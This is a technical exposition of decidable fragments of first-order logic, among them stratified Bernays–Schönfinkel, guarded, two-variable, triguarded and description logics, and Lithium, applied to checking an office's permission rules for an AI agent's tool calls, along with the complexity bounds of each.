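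Lewis proved the lower bound by using formulas to describe Turing machines with limited running time. Predicates with many arguments keep these descriptions short. If 0 and 1 are constants, 20 arguments can hold any 20-digit binary number, which is enough to number about a million moments, and 20 more can number about a million memory cells. Short universal rules can then describe how each moment of a very long computation determines the next. Since P is smaller than NEXPTIME, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide the whole class.

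The office's rules have no predicates with 20 arguments, and a fixed limit on the number of arguments makes permission questions easier. Halpern and Weissman proved that, for universal policies and environments without function symbols, such a limit places the questions at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Without the limit, the questions are as hard as the complement of NEXPTIME, in which each "no" answer has an exponentially long certificate.

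Limiting the number of arguments a predicate can take keeps the description of a structure short. Over 40 objects, a predicate with two arguments has 1,600 possible facts, while one with ten has about 10¹⁶. With the limit, a program can show that a permission does not follow by guessing a short list of facts. But it must also check that every rule holds in the structure those facts describe, and for a rule with many variables this check is a second search inside the first.

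Halpern and Weissman also show that the second search is unavoidable in general. They start from the problem of deciding whether, for every assignment of truth values to the propositions Q₁ to Qₘ, some assignment to the propositions P₁ to Pₙ makes a given formula true. They replace each Qⱼ with a ground atom Qⱼ(c), which may be true or false in a structure, and each Pₖ with an atom Pₖ(xₖ) containing a variable. They then add the facts that each Pₖ is true of c and false of another constant, c′, so choosing c or c′ for xₖ sets the truth value of Pₖ(xₖ). The resulting permission follows exactly when the answer to the original problem is yes.

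The problem remains hard even when the environment is limited to plain facts. Halpern and Weissman describe a policy that grants a permission if there are n different points, each linked to the next. When the facts describe a network of n points, the permission follows exactly when some path visits every point once, and finding such a path is NP-hard. The policy needs n variables, so it grows with the network.

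The computation needed therefore depends mainly on how many variables a single rule has. R1 has two and R3 has three. If no rule may have more than three, the number of instances of each rule grows at most as the cube of the number of constants, which keeps the problem given to the propositional solver manageable in size. Propositional satisfiability is NP-complete, so the solver may still be slow, but the bound is far better than the one for the full class.

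A firm can also add some arithmetic to its rules without raising the worst-case complexity. Voigt and Weidenbach proved that deciding satisfiability remains NEXPTIME-complete when rules may compare a variable with a fixed number, as in "the amount is over 10,000". The problem becomes undecidable if rules may also compare the difference between two variables with a number.

### Why R2 and R4 need sorts

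R2 requires an approver for every permitted payment, so its quantifiers are in the order ∀∃, and R4 has the order ∀∃∃. Neither rule belongs to the class. (The guarded fragment, which restricts quantifiers differently, does admit R2.) Skolemization shows what goes wrong. The approver can be different for each payment, so a constant can't replace the existential variable, and a function has to do so instead:

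∀p (MayPay(p) → Approved(approver(p),p)).

Grounding this rule for payment p17 introduces a new object, approver(p17). The rule applies to all objects, so the program must also ground it for approver(p17), which introduces approver(approver(p17)), and so on forever. But approver(p17) is a person, and a person has no approver. The extra instances arise only because ordinary first-order logic puts people and payments in one domain.

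Many-sorted logic gives each constant, variable and argument a sort, a type such as file, person or payment. The function approver takes a payment and returns a person, so approver(approver(p17)) is no longer a legal expression. *Paxos Made EPR* (Padon, Losa and colleagues, 2017) gives a general test based on a graph with a point for each sort. The graph has an arrow from sort s to sort t if a "there is" over t lies within the scope of a "for every" over s, or if a function takes an argument of sort s and returns an object of sort t. A set of sentences is stratified if the arrows form no cycle, and satisfiability is then decidable.

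R2 produces an arrow from payment to person, and R4 produces the same arrow. R1 and R3 produce none. The graph for the four rules is

payment → person  file

and it has no cycle, so the firm can use all four. Suppose the records name ten payments and twelve people. R2 introduces one possible approver for each payment, and R4 introduces two. Grounding therefore uses at most 12 + 3 × 10 = 42 names for people, and then it stops. The additional names do have a price, because R3 now has 42³ = 74,088 instances, up from 12³ = 1,728.

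With R4 available, the gate can draw conclusions about approvals that nobody has recorded. Suppose only Ana can approve payments:

∀x∀p (Approved(x,p) → x = ana).

If p17 is a large payment and the agent may make it, then R4 implies that two different people approved it, but the new rule implies that both are Ana. This is a contradiction, so the payment is forbidden. The gate can conclude this without looking up any approvals.

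Another rule can take the whole set out of the decidable class. Suppose the firm adds that every person receives a salary, which the agent may pay:

∀x∃p (MayPay(p) ∧ Salary(p,x)).

This rule produces an arrow from person to payment, which forms a cycle with the arrow from R2. Ana's salary needs an approver, the approver needs a salary, and so on, so grounding no longer ends. Neither rule causes this problem alone, which is why *Inferring Invariants with Quantifier Alternations* (2021) recommends treating stratification as a property of a whole query rather than of individual formulas.

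With a cycle, a solver may still find an answer, but it isn't guaranteed to. Here a small structure satisfies both rules, since Ana can approve Ben's salary and Ben can approve Ana's. A solver might find that structure, or it might keep introducing new people and payments forever.

The graph also depends on the question. To test whether R2 already follows from the other rules, an analyst adds the negation of R2, which requires a permitted payment that nobody has approved. The negation's quantifiers are in the order ∃∀, so it produces no arrow. But the negation of "one person approves every payment" is "for every person, there is a payment that they did not approve", which produces an arrow from person to payment. Padon and colleagues had to allow for both cases because each of their checks uses the same sentences once as assumptions and once in negated form.

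Nelson and colleagues extended the test to sorts that contain other sorts. Suppose every manager is an employee. "Every manager has a deputy among the employees" passes the test. If the records name five managers and another 20 employees, a satisfiable rule of this form has a structure with at most 30 employees, counting one deputy for each manager. "Every employee has a manager" fails because managers are employees and need managers themselves. Some sentences with this pattern of sorts are true only in infinite structures.

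The test takes time proportional to the length of the sentence. A second algorithm computes the size limit in cubic time, although the limit itself can be exponential. Margrave, a tool for analysing access-control and firewall policies, includes both. A firm could run the test after every rule edit and find out immediately which edit had completed a cycle.

### Rewriting a specification until it fits

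Padon and colleagues tested this approach on a much harder problem than an office's rules: Paxos, a family of protocols that lets networked computers agree on a value even if some of them stop or messages get lost. They wanted to prove that two computers can never decide on different values, however many computers there are.

The proof uses an invariant, which is a sentence that is true at the start and that no step of the protocol can make false. If INV is the invariant, TR describes one step and INV′ is the invariant after that step, the solver must show that

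INV ∧ TR ∧ ¬INV′

is unsatisfiable. A structure that satisfies the formula is a counterexample, and shows one particular step that breaks the invariant. The team used a tool called Ivy, which passes such formulas to the solver Z3.

Their first version of Paxos had four sorts: node (a computer), quorum (a group of nodes large enough to make a decision), round and value. Any two quorums must share a node, which produces an arrow from quorum to node. The most important part of the invariant required that, when a value was proposed in a round, then for every earlier round and every other value, each quorum contained a node that had left the earlier round without voting for that other value. A node had left a round if there was a message in which it joined a higher one. The sentence therefore had "there is" over nodes, rounds and values inside "for every" over rounds, values and quorums, which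 alone produced nine arrows, including loops from round to round and from value to value.

The team removed the cycles by storing the answer to the inner question in a new relation, left_round(n,r). Ivy generated the code that updates this relation whenever a node joins a higher round. The invariant could then refer to left_round directly, so its only "there is" ranged over nodes. A second stored relation, joined_round, removed the remaining cycles.

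The firm could treat its salary rule the same way. It could store a predicate Salaried(x), update it whenever a salary payment goes out, and require ∀x Salaried(x), which produces no arrow. It could also keep the rule that anyone with a salary payment is salaried, but it would have to leave out the converse, that every salaried person has a salary payment, because that would bring the cycle back. Any prohibition the solver then derives is still correct, since removing an assumption never creates new consequences. But the solver may miss some prohibitions, and it may report situations that can't occur, such as one in which Ana is salaried and has no salary payment.

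Padon and colleagues ran into this problem. After their first attempt, Ivy displayed a counterexample in which a node counted as having joined a round without ever sending the message for joining. They eliminated it by rewriting the step that proposes a value for a round so that it reads the votes directly. They then had to prove, using an additional invariant, that the rewritten step does the same as the original.

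The method requires a good deal of skilled work. The user has to provide the model, the stored relations, the rewritten steps, the invariant that justifies the rewriting and the final invariant, and may need to change any of them after a counterexample. For the Stoppable Paxos variant, the original rule for proposing commands led to formulas outside the decidable class, and rewriting it seemed difficult, so the team replaced it with a more permissive rule and proved that the protocol was still safe. They acknowledge that some cycles may be unavoidable. However, the same two stored relations worked for all six variants they verified.

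The rewriting made the solver fast and predictable. The main check averaged 1.0 to 4.7 seconds on a laptop, depending on the variant, and none of the ten runs per variant timed out. Z3 did not finish on the original version of any variant.

The team also tried the simpler remedy of giving a sort a fixed maximum size. "There is" over that sort then becomes a finite list of alternatives, and the sort's point disappears from the graph. With the original versions limited to two values and two rounds, the basic Paxos check finished in 1.2 seconds. With 16 rounds, at least seven of the ten runs for every variant exceeded the 300-second limit.

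Fixing a sort may work better for an office than it did for Paxos. A firm with twelve employees can list them all, which removes every cycle that passes through the sort person. The answers then apply only to those twelve people, so the firm has to repeat the analysis when it hires someone.

### Counterexamples that may be infinite

Some useful rules can't be stratified, and their counterexamples may all be infinite. *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) describes this as a real problem in verification, because a solver that looks for a finite counterexample will never finish. Elad and Shoham (2026) address it in *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property* by giving some infinite structures a finite description.

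No finite firm can satisfy the three delegation rules together: delegation is transitive, nobody delegates to themselves, and everybody has received authority from somebody. The integers satisfy them if Delegates(x,y) means x < y and the person who delegated to x is x − 1. This one-line description defines an infinite structure. A program can check it by substituting < for Delegates and x − 1 for the person who delegated to x, so the third rule becomes ∀x (x − 1 < x). The resulting sentences are about adding and comparing integers, and an algorithm can decide whether any such sentence is true.

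Elad and Shoham call a description of this kind a symbolic structure. It has finitely many nodes, each representing a set of integers or strings, and it defines every relation by a formula about those integers or strings. If every satisfiable sentence in a fragment is true in some symbolic structure, then satisfiability in that fragment is decidable. A program can search for a proof that a sentence is contradictory while also searching for a symbolic structure in which it is true, and one of the two searches must succeed.

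The hard part is proving that a suitable symbolic structure always exists. Elad and Shoham start from an arbitrary structure and group its objects by the simple statements that are true of them, such as "x comes before Ana" or "f(x) comes before x". A sentence contains only finitely many such statements, so there are finitely many groups. In the simplest case, where the order is total, each object named by a constant forms its own group, and every other group becomes a copy of the integers. Suppose the functions f, g and h stay within one group, and for every x in it, f(x) comes before g(x), g(x) before x, and x before h(x). The new structure can then use x − 2, x − 1 and x + 1 for f(x), g(x) and h(x).

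The construction works only under strict conditions. One sort may have functions from itself to itself, and an order relation on that sort must satisfy one of six sets of axioms. Apart from the order, no relation or function may take more than one argument of that sort. Outside the order axioms, the rules may use only one variable of that sort. No arrow may lead from that sort to another. Five of the six decidability results, one for each set of axioms, are new.

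The main new result covers tree-shaped orders, in which the objects before any given object form a single line. Delegation has this shape in a firm with one chain of command above each employee. R3 then becomes one of the order axioms, and R1, R2 and R4 meet the other conditions once functions replace their existential variables. The firm could add "everybody has received authority from somebody" and still be sure of an answer. It could not do so with the salary rule, which produces an arrow from person to payment, or with a rule about which employees have worked together, because that relation takes two people.

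If the program returns an infinite structure, there may still be no finite firm that can follow the rules, but the structure can help the rules' author find the mistake. In the delegation example, it shows a chain of command with no top. If the author exempts the owner from the third rule, a finite firm can satisfy all three.

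## What can guarded and two-variable rules say, and at what cost?

Grounding never ends if the firm requires an approver for every permitted payment (R2) and a salary for every person. The guarded fragment allows both rules and still guarantees an answer. It lets "for every" and "there is" appear in any order but restricts which objects a quantifier can range over.

The idea comes from modal logic, the logic of "possibly" and "necessarily". In first-order terms, "possibly φ" means that φ is true in some state y linked to the current state x. The quantifier ranges only over states linked to x. In *Modal Languages and Bounded Fragments of Predicate Logic* (1996), Andréka, van Benthem and Németi looked for larger parts of first-order logic that keep modal logic's good properties, including decidability. They found that limiting the number of variables did not preserve those properties, and proposed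 limiting quantifiers to linked objects instead.

### Which office rules are guarded?

A variable is free in a formula if no quantifier in that formula binds it. In *Finite Model Reasoning in Expressive Fragments of First-Order Logic*, Tendera (2017) defines the guarded fragment by three clauses.

- Every atomic formula belongs to it, including an equation such as a = b.
- Any combination of its formulas with ¬, ∧, ∨ and → belongs to it.
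- If ψ belongs to it, and α is an atomic formula that contains all the free variables of ψ, then ∀x̄ (α → ψ) and ∃x̄ (α ∧ ψ) belong to it, where x̄ is any list of variables from α.

The atom α is the guard. If x is the only free variable of ψ, the equation x = x can be the guard, so the restriction only matters when ψ has two or more free variables.

R1 is guarded. Its quantifiers are ∀f∀r, and the atom before the arrow, MaySend(f,r), contains both variables.

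Both quantifiers in R2 have guards. MayPay(p) guards ∀p because p is the only free variable in the rest of the rule. Approved(a,p) guards ∃a because it contains both a and p.

R3 is not guarded. It would need one atom containing x, y and z, and Delegates takes only two arguments. Nesting the quantifiers does not help. In

∀x∀y (Delegates(x,y) → ∀z (Delegates(y,z) → Delegates(x,z))),

the inner guard Delegates(y,z) lacks x, which is free in Delegates(x,z).

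R4 is not guarded either. It compares two approvers of one payment, so it needs an atom containing a, b and p. But the firm can get the same effect by recording which approver signed first:

∀p (MayPay(p) → (Large(p) → (∃a (Approved(a,p) ∧ First(a,p)) ∧ ∃a (Approved(a,p) ∧ ¬First(a,p))))).

In the split version, one approver has the mark First and another lacks it, so they are different people and R4 follows. Conversely, if a state satisfies R4, the firm can mark one approver of each large payment as the first. The two versions therefore entail the same permissions and prohibitions, as long as no other rule mentions First.

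Blanket permissions are a more common problem. The rule that auditors may receive every file, ∀f∀r (Auditor(r) → MaySend(f,r)), has no atom before the arrow that contains both f and r. Kieroński (2019), in *One-Dimensional Guarded Fragments*, describes the limitation in general terms: guarded formulas express only local properties, and cannot state that everything of one kind bears some relation to everything of another. A gate can avoid the problem because it always has a particular request in front of it. If it records the request as a fact, the firm can write

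∀f∀r (Requested(f,r) → (Auditor(r) → MaySend(f,r))),

which is guarded. The rule now permits only what the agent has asked to do, and the gate never has to rule on anything else.

### Why guarded rules are decidable

Suppose that in a small firm Ana approves Ben's salary and Ben approves Ana's. We can replace this circle with an endless line: Ana, her salary, a copy of Ben who approves it, that copy's salary, a copy of Ana who approves that, and so on. Every copy has the same facts around it as the original. A guarded rule is true of the line exactly when it is true of the circle, because each quantifier only reaches objects that share a fact with the ones already picked out.

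This construction, called unravelling, turns any structure that satisfies a set of guarded rules into a tree-like one that also satisfies them. It does not preserve R3, because R3 connects x with z even when no fact contains both.

A program can avoid building the infinite tree by considering only small groups of objects, no larger than the longest list of arguments or variables in the rules. For each group, it records which facts hold among the members, and there are only finitely many such patterns. The program deletes every pattern that breaks a rule by itself. Then it repeatedly deletes any pattern that requires a further object, such as an approver, if no remaining pattern supplies one. When it can delete nothing more, the rules are satisfiable if the remaining patterns cover the known facts. In the salary example, the program stops once it has a pattern for a person with a salary and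 one for a salary with an approver, since each supplies what the other requires.

The tree is usually infinite, but Andréka and colleagues, and later Erich Grädel, proved that every satisfiable guarded sentence is also true in some finite structure. So if a guarded rule set can be satisfied at all, some finite firm can satisfy it. The theorem also implies that no guarded sentence is equivalent to R3. "Nobody delegates to themselves" and "everybody has received authority from somebody" are both guarded, and together with R3 they are true only in infinite structures. If a guarded sentence could replace R3, the three would be guarded and satisfiable but have no finite model, which contradicts the theorem.

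It used to be difficult to prove that every satisfiable guarded sentence is satisfied by some finite structure. Grädel's proof relied on a deep combinatorial theorem and gave a triply exponential bound on the size of the structure. Bárány, Gottlob and Otto (2013), in *Querying the Guarded Fragment*, reduced the bound to doubly exponential, which is optimal. Fiuk (2026), in *Random Models and the Guarded Fragment*, found a much simpler proof of the same bound. The proof uses any structure that satisfies the sentence, finite or infinite, to define a random procedure that generates a structure with n objects. Once n passes a threshold that depends only on the sentence, the random structure satisfies the sentence with positive probability, so a finite structure that satisfies it must exist.

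A small example shows why randomness works. Suppose everybody must have received authority from somebody, and nobody may delegate back to a person who delegated to them. For each pair among ten people, choose at random, with equal chances, whether the first delegates to the second, the second to the first, or neither. The second rule then holds automatically. A given person has received no authority with probability (2/3)⁹, or about 2.6 percent, so the chance that this happens to any of the ten is at most 26 percent, and at least 74 percent of the random tables satisfy both rules. Three people delegating in a circle would also satisfy them, but with the random method we don't have to find such a pattern. The argument would fail if we added R3, because whether Ana delegates to Chen would then depend on the delegations through people between them.

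Fiuk's bound for a sentence of length n is 2^(2^(C·n·log n)), for some constant C, and some sentences have smallest structures that grow at that rate. The paper also replaces the random choices with fixed ones computed by hash functions, so the structure can be built deterministically.

### What guarding costs

In 1999 Grädel proved that satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete for the guarded fragment, and EXPTIME-complete if the number of arguments per predicate is bounded. Deciding whether guarded rules entail a guarded conclusion has the same complexity.

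The number of patterns explains both bounds. The office's rules, including the one about salaries, use four predicates with one argument and four with two. Over two objects, these give 24 possible facts and 2²⁴ patterns, or about 17 million. A single predicate with ten arguments has 10¹⁰ possible facts over ten objects, which give 2 to the power 10¹⁰ patterns.

Bednarczyk and Kieroński (2025), in *Guarded Fragments Meet Dynamic Logic*, restate Grädel's result in a form more useful to rule writers. The running time is polynomial in the length of the rules, exponential in the size of the vocabulary and doubly exponential in the largest number of arguments a predicate takes. A firm can therefore add many rules about the same predicates with only a modest increase in running time, while each new predicate can multiply it. Constants, such as names for people and files, do not raise the bounds.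 Balder ten Cate and Massimo Franceschet proved that guarded formulas with a bounded number of variables stay in EXPTIME with any number of constants.

Tool calls often have many arguments: an email has a sender, recipients, a subject, a body and attachments. The firm can keep predicates short by treating each call as an object c and recording its parts separately, as in File(c,f) and Recipient(c,r). R1 is still guarded in this form:

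∀c (Call(c) → ¬(∃f (File(c,f) ∧ Secret(f)) ∧ ∃r (Recipient(c,r) ∧ External(r)))).

This works because R1 checks the file and the recipient separately. A rule that the recipient must own the file compares the two directly, so it needs an atom that contains both f and r. Splitting up the call removes that atom, so the firm would have to keep the longer predicate for such rules and accept the higher computational complexity.

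### Asking unguarded questions

The rules may be guarded even if a question about them is not. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether some payment's recipient has delegated authority to the person who approved it:

∃a∃p∃r (Approved(a,p) ∧ PaidTo(p,r) ∧ Delegates(r,a)).

No atom contains all three variables, and the three facts form a triangle. A question of this form is a conjunctive query, the database term for asking whether objects exist that satisfy a list of atoms. Bárány and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a query follows from guarded rules and an incomplete set of facts is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same class as satisfiability. The answer is the same whether one considers all structures or only finite ones.

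Their method again uses the tree-like structures. A triangle can match part of a tree only if some of its corners coincide or the match otherwise takes a tree-like form. The program therefore replaces the query with a list of tree-shaped alternatives, each a guarded formula, and tests whether the rules guarantee that at least one is true. Proving that this also works for finite structures was the hard part, because folding an infinite tree into a finite structure can create new triangles. Bárány and colleagues fold it so that any circles are too long for the query to match.

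The result lets the firm write some prohibitions that aren't guarded, such as a ban on the triangle. Entailment reduces to satisfiability, so a program that can answer a query q can also handle ¬q as a rule. The firm can ban any pattern that it can describe as a list of atoms, and it can ban several patterns at once. R3 requires a new fact, Delegates(x,z), so it is not a ban of this kind.

The firm can restore R3 if only people on record delegate. Bárány and colleagues describe weakly guarded rules, in which the guard has to cover only variables that might stand for unrecorded objects, such as the unknown approver that R2 requires. A program can first ground the other variables, replacing them with recorded names. The resulting instances of R3 have no variables, so they need no guard. But if the firm adds a rule that every approver has received authority from somebody, the unknown approver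 has an unknown delegator. R3 then applies to both, so grounding over the recorded names is no longer enough.

### Building in transitivity

If delegation can involve unrecorded people, the firm can also declare it transitive, which restricts the search to structures in which R3 holds. Decidability then depends on how many relations the firm declares transitive and where the rules use them. *Finite Satisfiability of the Two-Variable Guarded Fragment with Transitive Guards* (Kieroński and Tendera, 2016) sets out the conditions for guarded rules with two variables.

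- With one transitive relation, which the rules may use anywhere, satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete.
- With two transitive relations, which the rules may use anywhere, it is undecidable.
- With any number of transitive relations that appear only as guards, it is 2EXPTIME-complete.

The office could easily reach the undecidable case. Besides delegation, it might want to declare that a folder inside another folder is also inside everything that contains the second one. The rules would then have to use both relations only as guards. "Whoever acts on an outsider's authority is an outsider" meets this condition, since Delegates only selects the pairs that the rule covers:

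∀x∀y (Delegates(x,y) → (External(x) → External(y))).

"Whoever manages someone has delegated authority to them" does not, because Delegates appears in the conclusion.

The guards-only condition also works for rules with more than two variables, but adding names can make the rules undecidable. Kieroński, Rudolph and Šimkus (2026), in *The Triguarded Fragment*, point out that the guarded fragment with transitive guards becomes undecidable if it has both equality and constants, which act as names. Suppose the rules require that everyone has delegated to Ana and that Ana has delegated to everyone. By transitivity, everyone has then delegated to everyone. Delegates(x,y) is now true of every pair, so it can guard any formula about two objects without restricting it. Kieroński and colleagues conjecture that the fragment with constants is decidable if it lacks equality. An office whose records consist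 of names would have to rely on that conjecture or use a smaller fragment.

Transitivity also means that we can no longer count on answering unguarded questions. Bednarczyk and Kieroński proved that answering conjunctive queries is undecidable even with two variables and a single transitive relation that appears only in guards. Once delegation is transitive, there may therefore be no reliable way to answer the auditor's triangle query, although guarded questions can still be answered.

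Their main result, which is more encouraging, lets guards describe paths, including "a chain of one or more delegations", which no first-order formula can express. Satisfiability remains 2EXPTIME-complete as long as the language has neither equality nor constants and the relations forming the paths appear only in guards. The firm could then require that every owner's authority reach some approver through a chain of any length. Guards can also combine several paths, for example to require that two people be linked by both delegation and a reporting line. Kieroński and Tendera note that combining transitive guards in this way is undecidable, but that result depends on equality.

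### Two variables and counting

The two-variable fragment does not require guards, but it allows only two variables, which a formula may reuse. It includes the firm's blanket permission for auditors as first written. According to Tendera, every satisfiable sentence of the fragment is true in a structure of at most exponential size, and satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete. A third variable makes the problem undecidable, even if no predicate takes more than two arguments.

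Reusing variables is often enough. "Everyone who delegated to Ben has received authority from an employee" involves three people, but the rule can forget Ben before it introduces the third:

∀x (Delegates(x,ben) → ∃y (Delegates(y,x) ∧ Employee(y))).

R3 needs a separate variable for each person in the chain, because it compares the first person with the last. R4 likewise needs a variable for the payment p while it compares a with b. The split version of R4 needs only two variables, because it checks each approver separately.

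Declaring delegation transitive is riskier in two-variable logic than in the guarded fragment. *On the Satisfiability Problem for Fragments of the Two-Variable Logic with One Transitive Relation* reports that two transitive relations again make satisfiability undecidable. *On the satisfiability problem for fragments of the two-variable logic* (2018) establishes decidability with one transitive relation for formulas in which that relation guards every existential quantifier.

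Counting quantifiers make R4 simpler. If ∃≥2 means "there are at least two", the rule becomes

∀p ((MayPay(p) ∧ Large(p)) → ∃≥2 a Approved(a,p)).

Counting quantifiers also express upper limits, which no extra mark like First can express. For example, "Nobody approves more than 20 payments" uses ∃≤20. R5 still does not fit, because it adds up amounts of money rather than counting objects. Satisfiability for two variables with counting is still NEXPTIME-complete, but adding counting to the full guarded fragment makes satisfiability undecidable.

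Satisfiability remains decidable when guarded rules can count, provided they use only two variables. In *Complexity of the Guarded Two-Variable Fragment with Counting Quantifiers*, Pratt-Hartmann proved that satisfiability over finite structures is in EXPTIME for this fragment, and gave a simple new proof of the same bound for all structures. The counting limits can be large because the bound assumes they are written in binary, where 1,000 takes only ten digits.

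The algorithm translates the rules into equations about the number of objects of each kind. Suppose every payment has exactly two approvers and every person approves exactly one payment. Then there are twice as many people as payments. If every payment is also one person's salary, and every person receives exactly one salary, there are as many people as payments. No firm with a finite number of employees can satisfy both equations, though an infinite one can. A firm should therefore use the finite version of the test, which accepts only whole numbers as solutions. Solving the equations also avoids building a structure that satisfies the rules, which may need doubly exponentially many objects.

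The EXPTIME bound holds only if the language has no constants. Pratt-Hartmann notes that a single constant makes the problem NEXPTIME-hard. Without constants, two separate copies of a firm satisfy the same guarded rules as one, so the rules can't express that there is only one Ana. They can still express that each payment has at most one approver, and it then follows from R4 that the agent may make no large payments. But a rule that only Ana can approve payments needs a constant for her, so the firm has to use the unguarded version with counting, where the bound is NEXPTIME.

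### How far the restrictions can stretch

The triguarded fragment combines the guarded and two-variable fragments. It requires a guard only when the formula under a quantifier has three or more free variables. It therefore allows a rule that neither of the others does, such as "for every two employees, some manager can settle their disputes":

∀x∀y ((Employee(x) ∧ Employee(y)) → ∃m Settles(m,x,y)).

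No atom guards x and y, but they are the only free variables in the formula after ∀x∀y. The formula after ∃m has three free variables, and Settles(m,x,y) guards it.

In exchange, rules may not equate two variables, though they may equate a variable with a name, as in x = ana. If rules could use equality freely, the fragment could express every sentence of Gödel's class with equality, in which quantifiers have the order ∀∀∃…∃. Warren Goldfarb proved in 1984 that satisfiability for that class is undecidable. The split version of R4 avoids this problem because it uses no equation.

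Kieroński and colleagues proved that satisfiability for the triguarded fragment is complete for N2EXPTIME, the nondeterministic counterpart of 2EXPTIME. If the number of arguments a predicate can take is limited to a fixed number, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so the office's checks would have the same worst-case complexity as with two-variable rules alone. When the rules are fixed and only the data varies, the problem is NP-complete, and the upper bound also covers guarded rules that do not equate variables. Every satisfiable triguarded sentence is true in some finite structure. Fiuk's random method also proves this, with the same doubly exponential bound on the structure's size as for guarded sentences. Kieroński showed that allowing unguarded formulas with three free variables would make the fragment undecidable, because it would then contain the undecidable three-variable fragment.

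The adjacent fragment restricts the order of variables instead. A formula introduces its variables in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and neighbouring arguments of a predicate may differ by at most one in their numbering. Delegates(x₁,x₂) and Delegates(x₃,x₂) are allowed, but Delegates(x₁,x₃) is not. R3 therefore fails only at its conclusion. The fragment does include some rules that have three variables and no guards, such as "no agent sends any secret file to every client":

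∀x₁ (Agent(x₁) → ¬∃x₂ (Secret(x₂) ∧ ∀x₃ (Client(x₃) → Sent(x₁,x₂,x₃)))).

Bednarczyk, Kojelis and Pratt-Hartmann (2023), in *On the Limits of Decision*, proved that satisfiability for three variables is in NEXPTIME and that each further variable adds at most one exponential to the bound. Satisfiability for the whole fragment is in TOWER, the class of problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of exponentials, whose height here grows with the rules. They also showed that relaxing the ordering condition or combining the fragment with the guarded one makes satisfiability undecidable. A firm that writes rules with three variables therefore has to choose between the two fragments.

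### Description logics as the practical version

All the agent gates introduced earlier use other rule languages or fixed checks in code instead of the guarded fragment. A gate that only evaluates rules on known facts would gain little from the fragment, because that evaluation always terminates anyway.

The fragment's closest relatives in practical use are description logics, which people use to define the terms of a subject area and draw conclusions from incomplete facts about it. Most of them translate directly into guarded or two-variable formulas, and Kieroński and colleagues note that efficient reasoning programs support them. These logics have no variables. They combine classes of objects, such as Secret, with relations between two objects, such as Delegates. All four office rules fit:

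- R1: Secret ⊑ ∀MaySend.¬External
- R2: MayPay ⊑ ∃ApprovedBy.⊤
- R3: Delegates is transitive
- R4: MayPay ⊓ Large ⊑ ≥2 ApprovedBy.⊤

The sign ⊑ means that everything in the class on the left is also in the class on the right, ⊓ means "and", and ⊤ is the class of everything. ApprovedBy is Approved with its arguments swapped. The line for R1 means that anything secret may go only to non-external recipients.

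Without R3, these rules belong to a description logic called ALCQI, which lies inside Pratt-Hartmann's guarded fragment with counting and so has the EXPTIME bound. With R3, the firm can use SROIQ, a larger logic that underlies the web ontology language OWL 2. SROIQ lets users declare relations transitive but doesn't let them count over those relations. R4 is still allowed because it counts approvals, not delegations. Kieroński and Tendera report that satisfiability for SROIQ is N2EXPTIME-complete. This is a worst-case result, and Kieroński and colleagues point out that some reasoning programs have been fast on practical problems despite high worst-case complexity. For the triguarded fragment, Kieroński and colleagues list efficient algorithms as future work.

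However, a description-logic reasoner would be a poor replacement for evaluation at a gate because it makes the open-world assumption. If a payment's approval is missing from the records, evaluating R2 blocks the payment, but the reasoner infers that somebody must have approved it. That inference is right for an analyst working out what the rules imply, but it is dangerous at a gate that must check whether anyone has approved the payment.

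The table shows which fragments each rule fits and the worst-case complexity of testing satisfiability. "Split" means that R4 fits only in the version with a first approver. "Declared" means that R3 fits only as a built-in property of Delegates.

| Language | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernays–Schönfinkel class | yes | with sorts | yes | with sorts | NEXPTIME-complete without sorts |
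| Guarded fragment | yes | yes | no | split | 2EXPTIME-complete; EXPTIME-complete with bounded arguments |
| Guarded fragment with transitive guards | yes | yes | declared | split | 2EXPTIME-complete without constants |
| Two-variable fragment | yes | yes | no | split | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Two variables with counting | yes | yes | no | yes | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Guarded, two variables with counting | yes | yes | no | yes | EXPTIME-complete without constants |
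| Triguarded fragment | yes | yes | no | split | N2EXPTIME-complete; NEXPTIME-complete with bounded arguments |
| Adjacent fragment | yes | yes | no | split | TOWER-complete; in NEXPTIME with three variables |
| SROIQ | yes | yes | declared | yes | N2EXPTIME-complete |

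## Which rule languages answer permission questions in polynomial time?

No algorithm tests satisfiability in polynomial time for any of the languages in the table above. Lithium and Datalog restrict the form of rules more tightly and answer permission questions much faster. Lithium limits how rules can interact. Datalog rules can only derive new facts from known ones, but a rule can reuse its own results. Answering a question in Datalog takes polynomial time as long as the rules stay fixed and only the records grow.

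### Lithium: one rule at a time

Halpern and Weissman start from what they call standard policies, which have the form

∀x₁…∀xₙ ((ℓ₁ ∧ … ∧ ℓₖ) → Permitted(t,t′)),

or the same form with ¬Permitted(t,t′) as the conclusion. Each ℓ is a literal, meaning an atom or its negation. R1 fits:

∀f∀r ((Secret(f) ∧ External(r)) → ¬Permitted(agent, send(f,r))).

Here send is a function symbol, which the Bernays–Schönfinkel class excludes but Lithium does not.

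A variable is constrained if it appears inside Permitted. Both variables in R1 are constrained. In the rule that the agent may make any payment somebody has approved,

∀a∀p (Approved(a,p) → Permitted(agent, pay(p))),

p is constrained and a is not.

To find bipolar literals, we write each rule as a list of alternatives. R1 becomes

¬Secret(f) ∨ ¬External(r) ∨ ¬Permitted(agent, send(f,r)).

A literal is bipolar if the rules also contain its opposite, possibly after we substitute something for the variables. R1 by itself has no bipolar literals. If the firm adds the rule that auditors may receive every file, the list for that rule contains an unnegated Permitted(agent, send(f,r)), which forms a bipolar pair with the negated Permitted literal in R1.

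Halpern and Weissman's Theorem 4.1 applies to questions that meet four restrictions:

- The environment E contains only ground literals, such as Secret(payroll) or ¬External(ana).
- The policies P contain no bipolar literals.
- Neither E nor P mentions equality.
- Every variable in a policy is constrained in that policy.

A program can then decide whether a permission follows in time

O((|E| + |P| · |Permitted(t,t′)|) log |E|),

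where the bars stand for length in symbols. Doubling the number of rules at most doubles the time, and the time grows only slightly faster than the number of facts. The same holds for prohibitions.

The bound is this low because the first three restrictions guarantee that any permission that follows from the whole rule set also follows from a single rule, so the program can check the rules one at a time. To check whether R1 forbids sending the payroll file to Kline, it matches send(f,r) with send(payroll,kline), which gives both variables their values. It then only has to look up Secret(payroll) and External(kline). If a rule had an unconstrained variable, the request would not give that variable a value, and the program would have to search for one.

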